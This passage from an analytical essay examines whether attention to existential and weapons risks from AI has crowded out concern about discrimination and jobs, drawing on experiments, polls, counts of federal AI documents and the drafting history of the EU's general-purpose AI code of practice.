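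The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, a few results will look like real effects by chance. They corrected for this, so "significant" in the table means a result passed the usual 5% threshold after the correction.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
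| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | not asked | +0.25, significant |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

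The headlines made readers more convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Only one effect on views of immediate harms remained statistically significant after the correction. In the first study, people who had read about existential threats also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of a distraction effect.

The fall of 0.42 points in the second study should interest critics, although it narrowly missed significance (the corrected p-value was 0.051). People in the same study rated immediate harms as more likely, if anything. Perhaps after a story about the end of humanity, people think biased hiring programs are just as common but less serious. This is close to what critics such as Buolamwini fear, which is that people will still believe discrimination happens but will give it lower priority.

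The third study did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate was slightly positive, and its p-value of 0.45 implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But it had no British participants, so it couldn't show whether the effect was real in Britain. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

Hoes and Gilardi report in the article that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title. A commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the commentary makes a good point that any bias Hoes had did not favour the people who fear extinction, since she had announced the result by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom".

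Participants in the experiments also thought AI was significantly more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, even when they had just read about existential threats. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if the question is read literally, since an existential catastrophe would be far worse than a series of biased decisions. Some people may have used the impact scale to express general concern instead of comparing the size of the harms.

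### Would weapons stories have the same effect?

A participant could rate both existential and immediate risks nine out of ten, so the ratings can't show which one people would deal with first. The first two studies also included a ranking task, a petition for responsible AI development and questions about other social issues, but the article's conclusion about the distraction claim is based only on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Participants also gave their ratings shortly after reading five headlines. By 2024 even the control group had been exposed to a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of a small amount of additional exposure.

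Hoes and Gilardi defined existential risk mainly as AI systems escaping human control. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that such stories affect people less than one might expect partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily picture themselves in the story. A terrorist with a virus is easier to picture than an AI escaping human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans surveyed were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so.

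A more believable threat might take up more of people's worry, but it might also make them warier of AI in general. The rise in concern about immediate harms in the first study makes the second possibility somewhat more likely. Repeating the experiment with headlines about bioweapons would be easy and would provide much better evidence than this guess.

The participants were also members of the public, while much of the argument about crowding out concerns officials and funders. A senator who cares as much as ever about discrimination may still spend a hearing on pathogens. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

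### Worry and attention

The idea that people have a limited capacity for worry is older than the argument about AI. According to *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, the psychologist Elke Weber coined the phrase "finite pool of worry" in 2006.

Weber later helped Sisco and colleagues test her idea of a finite pool of worry in research on climate change and COVID-19. They found that worry about the climate held up as attention to it fell, and that worries about the two threats tended to rise together. People's belief that the problems were related did not fully explain why the worries rose together. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

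British data show the same split. Evensen and colleagues, whose survey found that concern about the climate held up, also looked at around 124 million tweets from the UK. The virus seemed to affect what people tweeted. Tweets about climate change became less common, according to the British Psychological Society. They also contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose.

Not every study has found this. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on stress among young people, cites work in which climate worry fell during the pandemic and wars. It also notes that pressing daily problems may reduce climate anxiety, especially for people who are already struggling.

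In these cases a close threat may have displaced a distant one. COVID-19 was filling hospitals, while the worst effects of climate change were decades away. Critics of AI catastrophe talk claim the reverse, that a distant threat displaces close ones. If even a pandemic barely reduced worry about the climate, a hypothetical plague seems unlikely to make people stop worrying about their jobs. But news about a hypothetical plague could still take space that journalists would otherwise have given to hiring software, even if readers cared about hiring software as much as before.

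### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald made an early attempt to measure whether growing interest in existential risk from AI had displaced concern for current harms. That interest had jumped in the spring, after the release of GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause in AI training, and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI scientists and executives. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, described himself as closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those focused on current harms.

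His most ambitious test used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. A simple comparison would be misleading, because a popular new chatbot makes people search for everything to do with AI, including both extinction and bias. So his causal model worked like this:

- Interest in AI generally affects interest in existential risk.
- Interest in AI generally and interest in existential risk both affect interest in a current harm, or in a person or organisation that campaigns about it.
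- Each of the three also depends on other influences that he didn't measure, which the model assumes are unrelated to one another.

If all this is right, one can control for general interest in AI and isolate the effect of interest in existential risk. Grunewald estimated that when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.4), while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5). These effects are fairly weak, since a rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move something from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

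He couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for all but four of the 14 topics. Searches rose for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, and by 0.4 for Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises the claims made for AI. Searches fell for copyright, and by 0.1 for "AI ethics". Journalists who write about extinction often ask a critic to respond, which may make the critic better known without teaching readers much about the harms. Four results can't establish that, and the estimate for "algorithmic bias" was positive, though too uncertain to count as a clear gain.

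Searches for copyright rose a lot after the spring of 2023, by 1.3 standard deviations. If the model is right, they would have risen even more without the interest in existential risk, so crowding out can happen even while total searches grow. But Grunewald warned that people search for copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI.

He also said that the model was not accurate and probably left out other influences, and he called the result weak evidence. One of his own checks supports that assessment. Interest in existential risk almost certainly increases interest in the people best known for warning about it, yet the estimates of this effect were only 0.1 to 0.3 for four of them and slightly negative for a fifth, the researcher Paul Christiano. A method that barely detects such an effect could easily miss a moderate distraction effect.

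AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the surge in news about extinction as before it, with sudden jumps for Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on current harms, went from receiving $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but didn't say over what period.

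Grunewald pointed out that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so their funding might not yet reflect any change in fashion. Some funders may also have given more because they feared that current harms were being forgotten. On policy, he thought the breadth of Biden's executive order was evidence against distraction, and the Bletchley summit was weaker evidence for it.

Overall, he saw some reason to think that attention to existential risk had not, so far, reduced attention or money for current harms. He also came to think the dispute was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That may be true of individuals, but governments have to divide their time and money before everyone agrees. His data end in 2023, before most of the policies that focused on weapons.

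Searches and followers are indirect measures of attention, and news coverage would be a better one. Hoes and Gilardi say that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes, citing a 2023 study by Roe and Perkins of British headlines about ChatGPT. This doesn't show whether stories about biased software became rarer. To find out, researchers would need to count the articles about each harm over several years and check whether coverage of other harms fell when weapons were in the news, much as Zhu did for the budget deficit and the Gulf War.

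### What the public fears most

After years of warnings about AI catastrophes, most Americans in late 2025 still worried more about ordinary harms. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, which YouGov ran in November and December 2025. Respondents said which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally, and how much. Job loss was the top concern overall (64%) and in every state, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%).

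The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that AI "going rogue" came last, at 27%. More people named terrorism, but it was not among the most common fears, which also included criminal use and surveillance. These results are worth checking against other polls because an AI company has an interest in what the public thinks of AI. A Fox News poll of voters in April 2026 also found privacy and jobs near the top. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

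Discrimination is not among the five most common fears that Anthropic lists, which is a reason not to treat "present harms" as a single category. The public could be very worried about AI while caring little about the harm that AI ethics scholars have studied longest. But the survey doesn't show that fear of catastrophe caused this, and such an effect would be strange given that catastrophe came so low on the list. White-collar workers who fear for their jobs, for instance, may just be thinking of their own situation.

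The wording of a poll can make fear of catastrophe look rare or widespread. In September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents in the news, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Some of the difference from Anthropic's 27% may be a real change, but it is much easier to agree with a direct question than to pick one item from a list of 20.

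Concern for workers was also high that month. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in which about eight in ten wanted the US government to make protecting workers a high priority. About eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control, so at least six in ten must have wanted both.

Fear of job losses has also grown. Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024 and June 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The share who thought so rose in every age group, and rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Because AI improved a great deal in those two years, fear might have risen even more without talk of catastrophe, but such talk didn't stop the rise.

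Specialists rank the risks differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey behind the 12% estimate that Axios cited, 272 experts chose the three types of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks, which the survey combined, came first at 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. There was no consensus, since nearly three-quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three. Centralisation of power's close second place also suggests that concern about weapons had not displaced concern about it. But job loss, the public's greatest fear, was not in the experts' top five. They may have good reasons, because a pandemic would be much worse than a recession. Still, if the focus on weapons has displaced concern about jobs, it has more likely done so among specialists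 than among the public, and governments usually turn to specialists when they write rules for AI.

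## Which harms governments' AI documents address

US federal documents on AI mention weapons somewhat more often than discrimination, and both far more often than lost jobs or concentrated power. The most detailed count, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), checked 684 documents for 24 kinds of AI risk.

### What 684 federal documents cover

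The documents come from AGORA, a database that also holds the four senators' framework on extreme risks. They include laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance whose last major activity, such as being proposed or enacted, was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. AGORA covers only texts that deal directly with AI. It also splits up long laws, so a section about AI in a defence act counts as a separate document.

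Each document has a score from 1 to 3 for each risk:

- 1 means that the document doesn't mention the risk.
- 2 means a brief mention, no longer than a few sentences, with no specific measures against the risk.
- 3 means that the document sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

To score above 1, a document has to address the danger itself. A programme to train workers in AI, for example, would not count as covering job losses unless the document mentioned that AI might eliminate jobs.

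Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored 684 documents for 24 risks, making more than 16,000 judgments. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind AGORA, reports that researchers chose Claude after comparing five models with six human reviewers. Claude did best, but the comparison covered only six documents, a small test for a job of this size.

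The table shows the results for the harms at issue in this dispute. The numbers in brackets are documents that scored 3.

| Harm | Documents that mention it (in detail) | Share of all 684 that mention it | Share of mentions that are detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (48) | 16% | 43% |
| Discrimination | 87 (37) | 13% | 43% |
| Misalignment | 38 (10) | 6% | 26% |
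| Inequality and job quality | 36 (7) | 5% | 19% |
| Power centralisation | 21 (1) | 3% | 5% |

Documents that mentioned discrimination were as likely to cover it in detail as documents that mentioned weapons were to cover weapons. These figures don't fit the simplest version of the critics' argument, that officials wrote about weapons and forgot about discrimination. Detailed coverage of jobs and power centralisation was much rarer. Only one document in the collection set out detailed measures against power centralisation, compared with 48 for weapons and cyberattacks.

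Misalignment also received little coverage, which gives the safety researchers' complaint some support. But the category of AI with dangerous capabilities appeared in 123 documents, 40 of which covered it in detail. This category includes deception, a system's ability to spread copies of itself, and help with weapons. Some of the documents that raise concerns about loss of control are probably counted there.

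None of these harms was the main subject of federal documents on AI. Almost half (332) mentioned security weaknesses in AI systems, such as an attacker tricking a model into unsafe behaviour, while 251 mentioned the danger that competition between companies or countries would lead them to release unsafe systems, and 184 mentioned privacy. If one topic did crowd out jobs, it could have been security, competition or privacy rather than weapons.

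### Problems with the counts

The figure for weapons may be wrong because of a labelling mistake. The original list of 24 risks has weapons and cyberattacks as category 4.2 and fraud as 4.3. Hung and colleagues swap the two names, but their appendix keeps the descriptions in the original order. It therefore pairs the weapons label, given to 112 documents, with a description of fraud, and the fraud label, given to 160, with a description of weapons.

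The table above follows the category names, but the labels for fraud and for weapons and cyberattacks may be swapped. Only 20% of the documents labelled as fraud mention the finance industry, which is surprisingly low for fraud but much easier to explain if those documents are about weapons. If the labels are swapped, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, 62 of them in detail, and weapons would lead discrimination by 73 documents rather than 25. The low figures for jobs and power would not change.

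Even a correct figure would be a poor measure of the focus on weapons of mass destruction, because the category combines CBRN weapons with malware, explosives and lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. A bill about hackers or a section of a defence act about armed drones could count, although neither concerns a terrorist asking a chatbot about anthrax. The number of documents that deal with CBRN weapons cannot exceed the category's total and may be a good deal lower.

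The list has the opposite problem with discrimination, which it splits into two categories. The one in the table, which 87 documents mention, covers unfair treatment and misrepresentation of groups. The other, which 84 documents mention, covers systems that work less well for some groups than for others, like the face-analysis systems that Buolamwini tested. Many documents presumably mention both, but the paper doesn't say how many, so the number that mention at least one could be anywhere from 87 to 171. More documents may therefore mention discrimination in this broader sense than mention weapons.

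Attention to power is also harder to count than the table suggests, because the power category mainly covers the concentration of wealth and resources in a few hands. Malicious surveillance and automated censorship, which a government might use to stay in office, are in a separate category with disinformation. That category appears in 130 documents, 50 of which cover it in detail.

The model also makes mistakes. A systematic check of its coding is still under way, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, the project that produced the scores. The Initiative found that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a text merely uses governance language. It warns against using the high score for "governance failure" at all, because the model handles that term too poorly. The tendency to overstate coverage is less of a concern for the low scores for jobs and power,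 but with only 21 or 36 documents, a few errors would make a big difference.

The database counts a bill that died in committee the same as an enacted law, and a minor provision the same as a major executive order. Its total measures what officials wrote about more than what they required anyone to do. It also omits general laws, which matters most for discrimination and jobs. An American employer who uses biased software to reject applicants may break civil-rights laws that never mention AI. Competition law also applies to AI companies without a special statute. Coverage of weapons is incomplete too, because some national security documents are secret and could not be included.

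### The defence bill and everything else

The security slant comes partly from how Congress passes laws, which has little to do with chatbots and biology. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from the National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that authorise military spending. These acts are enormous and nearly always pass, so members of Congress attach many other provisions to them. Someone who wants an AI provision to become law therefore has a good reason to make it about defence.

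The defence act for fiscal year 2023 contributed the largest share of these documents. Congress passed it in December 2022, before Casagrande took test tubes to the White House briefing and before Amodei testified. The documents therefore already leaned towards security before the focus on weapons of mass destruction became prominent. Most of the security material concerned the armed forces' own use of AI, such as a pilot scheme to improve aircraft refuelling.

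The enacted provisions also placed few demands on anyone. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, most of them commissioned studies, supported research or training, or brought people together, and relatively few dealt with risks or harms. Those that did most often addressed harms to health or safety, to rights or liberties, and to infrastructure. The provisions on rights covered issues such as online exploitation of soldiers' personal information, deepfakes, and Chinese AI companies that support detention camps in Xinjiang. They rarely addressed rights in the way AI ethics scholars would want, and they offered little to Americans turned down for a job by an algorithm.

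One provision called for a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI, so concern about weapons of mass destruction did reach enacted law. Overall, though, Congress wanted to use AI and, above all, to help the military use it. That enthusiasm is at least as likely as fear of biological attacks to have taken legislators' time from other AI harms.

### The missing comparison over time

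A single total for six years can't show whether documents on discrimination or jobs became rarer, or grew more slowly, once weapons became a prominent concern. Nearly all of the 87 documents on discrimination might date from before 2023, or they might have increased along with those on weapons.

Hung and colleagues used the documents' dates to choose their sample, so somebody could count the documents by year. The count would need to separate CBRN weapons from hacking, and enacted laws from proposals. It would also need to allow for delay, because several of the laws took more than a year to pass and one took 664 days. A law from 2024 may therefore reflect what worried people in 2022.

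Successive versions of the MIT mapping are a poor way to detect recent changes in what officials write about, because each version adds new documents to the old ones. An early version covered about 950 documents, and by April 2026 the researchers had mapped more than 1,000, as CSET announced. In both versions, security weaknesses ranked near the top and the devaluation of human work ranked near the bottom. But even a big change in what officials wrote during the previous few months would barely alter the ranking.

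In 2023 and 2024, the Senate subcommittee that heard Amodei held six hearings titled *Oversight of AI*. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes. The other four had general titles such as "Principles for Regulation". None was specifically about weapons, discrimination or jobs.

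Leach blames the technology companies, which supplied the overwhelming majority of the 21 witnesses, and argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look impossible or even un-American. If that is right, companies would have had this influence whichever danger they talked about. But Leach looked for themes in the testimony and did not count the minutes spent on each harm, and the series had no earlier hearings to compare.

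The clearest change over time is in Europe. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) used software that groups texts by topic to compare documents from the EU and other international bodies. The EU documents were largely about ethical AI before the EU's AI Act, and more about compliance and enforcement afterwards. The study describes this as a narrowing towards technical and regulatory matters. Officials may have talked less about ethics because they had started to act on it, rather than because other concerns crowded it out, since the law they were applying deals at length with discrimination.

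### Weapons, bias and jobs in one order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows why counting the harms a document mentions isn't enough. It had separate sections on safety and security, workers, and equity and civil rights, and a part on competition. It would probably score well on the three-point scale for weapons and discrimination, and quite well for jobs, but it called for very different actions from different people.

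| Danger | Main measures in the order |
|---|---|
| Weapons | Companies had to report on their largest models, including the results of tests for help with biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security had to study AI and CBRN threats. Agencies that paid for biological research had to make the researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. |
| Discrimination | Agencies had to check for and reduce discrimination when their own AI systems affected people's rights. The Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on fair hiring with AI, and the housing department had to do the same for software that screens tenants. |
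| Jobs | The president's economic advisers had to report on AI and the labour market. The Labor Department had to review help for displaced workers and publish good practice for employers. |
| Concentrated power | Agencies were to promote competition where their existing powers allowed. The order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers, including its power to make rules. |

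The order set the same 180-day deadline for the study of jobs and the study of CBRN threats, and it assigned them to different departments, so nobody had to drop one to do the other. In this respect, the order supports defenders of the focus on weapons, who say that a government can deal with several harms at once.

The critics can point to what the order required of companies. It newly required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and the tests it singled out concerned biological weapons, hacking, influence over events and self-copying. No developer had to report whether its model discriminated, and the Labor Department's good practices on AI were voluntary for employers.

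Part of this difference came from the law that Biden used. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from companies for national defence, and questions about biased hiring would have been hard to justify on those grounds. Discrimination was also already illegal in many of the settings the order covered, whereas no existing law required companies to check whether their chatbots could help make a pathogen, so a new duty was needed more for pathogens. Still, the order offered workers replaced by software only a report and some advice, and no existing law filled that gap.

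### The states

State legislatures have been much more active on AI than Congress. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures showing that they had enacted one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Given that growth, a fall in the share of laws that address discrimination would not necessarily mean fewer such laws.

Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts only laws that affect private companies that develop or use AI. For 2023 to 2025, it lists 27 such laws in 14 states and one federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

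In 2024, state legislators focused on high-risk systems that help make important decisions about people, as in Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. By 2025 they had moved towards a wider variety of narrow measures for particular uses and technologies, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. New York's RAISE Act, which concerns frontier models, is one of these. Broad laws about unfair decisions lost ground just as laws on frontier models appeared, which fits the critics' account. But the new laws cover many subjects, and one would expect them to cluster around frontier models if weapons had taken over the agenda.

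Reports by state committees suggest that enthusiasm for AI's benefits, and not only fear of weapons, can draw attention away from harms such as bias. Thirty-one states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of these had published reports, which Migineishvili and colleagues compared with academic research on AI risks. The reports called for balance but consistently gave more weight to benefits than to risks. Their discussions of risk were often cursory, and they tended to treat each risk in isolation rather than ask how the technology and its social setting combine to cause harm. One of the researchers works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on these issues, so the study may have been inclined to find that states should worry more. But the emphasis on benefits matches what happened in Congress.

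### Other countries

If the focus on weapons caused the neglect of workers, countries that pay little attention to weapons should protect workers better. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed how 135 countries and jurisdictions governed AI between November 2023 and September 2025. The index shows how common the neglect of workers is, but it can't compare the two harms directly because it starts from human rights and doesn't score policies on CBRN weapons.

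Nearly every government (126) had made some commitment to responsible AI, but only 39 protected workers. More governments (106) had active policies on AI literacy, which taught people to understand and use AI. Many of these countries have no company that builds frontier models and little reason to regulate one, so American fears about bioweapons are unlikely to explain their neglect of workers. Large gaps would also be likely in any country with few resources for enforcement.

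Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and leave human harms under-addressed, a complaint that resembles crowding out. For instance, a government might require reliability tests for a system without giving people a way to challenge what it decides about them. Khlaaf and colleagues make a similar complaint about compute thresholds, but Adams and colleagues' complaint applies to technical safety in general, and weapons are a small part of that.

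The index also found evidence that governments had put their policies into practice in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. The EU's AI Act alone accounted for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries had gained since the previous edition. Counting documents would not show that this one law added more enforceable protections than dozens of national strategies elsewhere.

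Politicians have discussed the threat AI poses to jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. When members talked about threats, 53.1% of what they said concerned lost jobs and insecure incomes, and another 19.5% concerned control over people at work. When they talked about regulation, the leading subject was copyright and protection for the media and creative industries, at 36.1%, ahead of rules on software that manages workers. The study covered only debates about work, so it can't show whether parliaments spent more time on weapons. It does suggest that legislators recognised the threat to jobs but gave it less attention when they discussed regulation.

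A smaller comparison of the best-known policies found similar results. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scored 21 policies against 29 risks on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 meant a policy had both protections and enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and social risks scored close to zero. The author chose the policies partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and included Anthropic's safety policy and the Bletchley summit declaration, which partly explains the low scores for jobs. But laws did not cover frontier AI risks well either, and the strongest coverage of those risks came from companies' voluntary policies.

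### Attention and expert priorities

Governments might write little about jobs and power because specialists consider those risks minor. The survey of 272 experts, in which weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern, is a good way to check this. The MIT researchers who ran it used the same list of 24 risks as the document study, so the results can be compared.

Experts who knew about a risk estimated how bad its effects would be between 2025 and 2030. If governments and companies simply carried on as they were, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives these average chances of a catastrophe:

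- 21% for weapons and cyberattacks (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%)
- 18% for power centralisation (12% to 25%)
- about 17% for misalignment

The intervals for weapons and power centralisation overlap too much to show that the experts as a group ranked one above the other. Their severity scores were almost equal, at 3.49 and 3.47 on a five-point scale. Yet federal documents mentioned weapons and cyberattacks more than five times as often as power centralisation, or more than seven times if the labels are wrong.

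Jobs show a similar mismatch. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11%, against 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, assuming cheap and practical precautions are taken. Yet federal documents mentioned inequality and unemployment about a third as often as weapons and cyberattacks. Experts' priorities help explain why federal documents on AI pay attention to weapons, but not why they cover jobs and power so little.

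Discrimination, by contrast, was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common top concerns, but more federal documents addressed it than addressed misalignment, jobs or power. Even for someone who trusts these experts, that is not enough to conclude that discrimination got more than its share of attention, because the survey asked about catastrophes within five years, and discrimination mostly harms people one decision at a time. The severity scale did allow for discrimination, but counted it as catastrophic only if it reached "systemic oppression at global scale".

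There is some reason to doubt the estimates. Different people rated each risk, and specialists may exaggerate the danger they study. The survey's designers also had to define a catastrophe for each kind of harm. For weapons it might be a million deaths, and for power it might be a permanent authoritarian government. They admit that these may not be equally bad. The experts also answered in late 2025, while many of the documents are years older.

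A government also can't work out from an 18% risk how many documents to write. One good statute may be more useful than 50 strategies, and some dangers need no new rules about AI. According to the survey's discussion, safeguards inside a model can't stop wealth and power from gathering in a few companies, so that is a job for competition policy and labour protections. The database would leave out any such law that didn't mention AI.

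## Where discrimination lost its place, and why

Successive versions of the same text can show when a harm was given less priority, which document counts can't. The clearest case is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination and CBRN weapons among the risks that companies had to assess. In March 2025 the drafters removed discrimination from the list but kept CBRN weapons.

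Other governments were retreating from work on bias at about the same time. Britain told its AI institute not to focus on bias, the Trump administration opposed most work on it, and Colorado postponed the main American law against discrimination by AI systems. These decisions had different causes, and fear of weapons seems to have been a minor one in most of them.

### From six risks to four

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights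 or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

Companies have to assess and reduce these risks, but the Act leaves the details open. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, with advice from nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups. Companies don't have to sign the code and can comply with the Act in other ways, but following it is the simplest way to satisfy the regulator.

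The list of risks that every signatory had to assess changed as follows:

| Version | Risks on the list | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | On the list |
| Second draft, winter 2024–25 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | On the list |
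| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, CBRN attacks or accidents, manipulation, loss of control | Among other risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks |

Some campaigners were unhappy even with the first draft. CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), objected that the draft listed cyberattacks and CBRN weapons first and discrimination last. It expected companies to put most of their effort into the risks the code named. It also saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of a CBRN attack, so it argued that focusing heavily on that danger "at the expense of other more concrete risks" would waste companies' limited capacity.

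The argument is stronger for small companies than for large ones, and CDT Europe was particularly worried about small firms and open-source projects. But the drafters wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final text, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. They had in mind companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can afford to test both whether a model could help someone make anthrax and whether it is racially biased.

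CDT Europe also wanted a broader entry on discrimination. It asked the drafters to remove "large-scale", because a minority may be small, and "illegal", because European law doesn't protect people from discrimination on some grounds, such as being poor. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) kept both words and also excluded deliberate misuse and lawful free expression. Its entry still covered the main worry, giving the examples of models that help make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people and of a single model that passes on illegal patterns to many products.

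The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the whole entry and moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks, together with privacy, sexual abuse images, the environment and many more. It also expanded the entry on CBRN weapons to include accidents as well as attacks.

After the move, a company had to define measurable levels of danger for each of the four risks still on the list, including at least one level it considered unacceptable. Such levels became optional for all other risks. A company had to consider discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. In a joint letter with other civil-society groups, CDT (2025) pointed out that the requirement for outside assessment covered only the risks that companies had identified. No outsider therefore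 had a duty to correct the omission if a company overlooked bias.

### What counts as "specific" to advanced models

The drafters gave two reasons for the change. They wanted to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed, though they still called those risks serious.

A language model from 2020 could already rank job applicants unfairly, but it couldn't have guided a novice through growing a virus. If "specific" means that only the most advanced models create the risk, help with the virus qualifies and unfair ranking doesn't. In their statement, the drafters call this test the core of the Act's definition and mention "challenging legal constraints". They also had a practical concern about how many models the stricter rules would cover. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵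 operations belongs in the stricter category, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. A strict reading of "specific" would help confine the rules to the most advanced models.

The Act's lead negotiators from the European Parliament and from Spain, which had represented the member states, disagreed in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge. They argued that the drafters had confused which models fall under the stricter rules with which risks developers must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether the stricter rules apply to it. Once they do, its developer has to assess all the systemic risks it poses, including risks to fundamental rights. The negotiators, who came from conservative, liberal, social democratic and green parties, said they had never meant to make this assessment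 voluntary.

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, defended the same reading, arguing that a risk can also become systemic simply because huge numbers of people use a model. They are not fully independent of the other critics, since Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT Europe and Caroli helped write the Act while working for one of the negotiators who signed the letter.

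The best legal argument for keeping discrimination on the European list comes from recital 110, a passage in the Act's introduction that explains systemic risk. The recital mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and lawmakers took it almost entirely from the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in the Hiroshima process. That process supplied the argument even though critics have described it as too concerned with catastrophe.

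The Act's wording still supports the drafters more than the negotiators admitted. The definition requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital can help a court interpret a law but can't override it. But the definition also names fundamental rights and refers to the models' reach, which suggests that lawmakers had more in mind than dangerous new abilities. Both readings are reasonable, and a different group of drafters could have kept discrimination without obviously breaking the law.

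CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also challenges the assumption that bias has little to do with advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones did, but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If some kinds of bias grow as models improve, the most advanced models may discriminate in ways that older ones don't. Research on one dialect can't establish that bias in general grows this way, but it is a good reason to test for the pattern before ruling it out.

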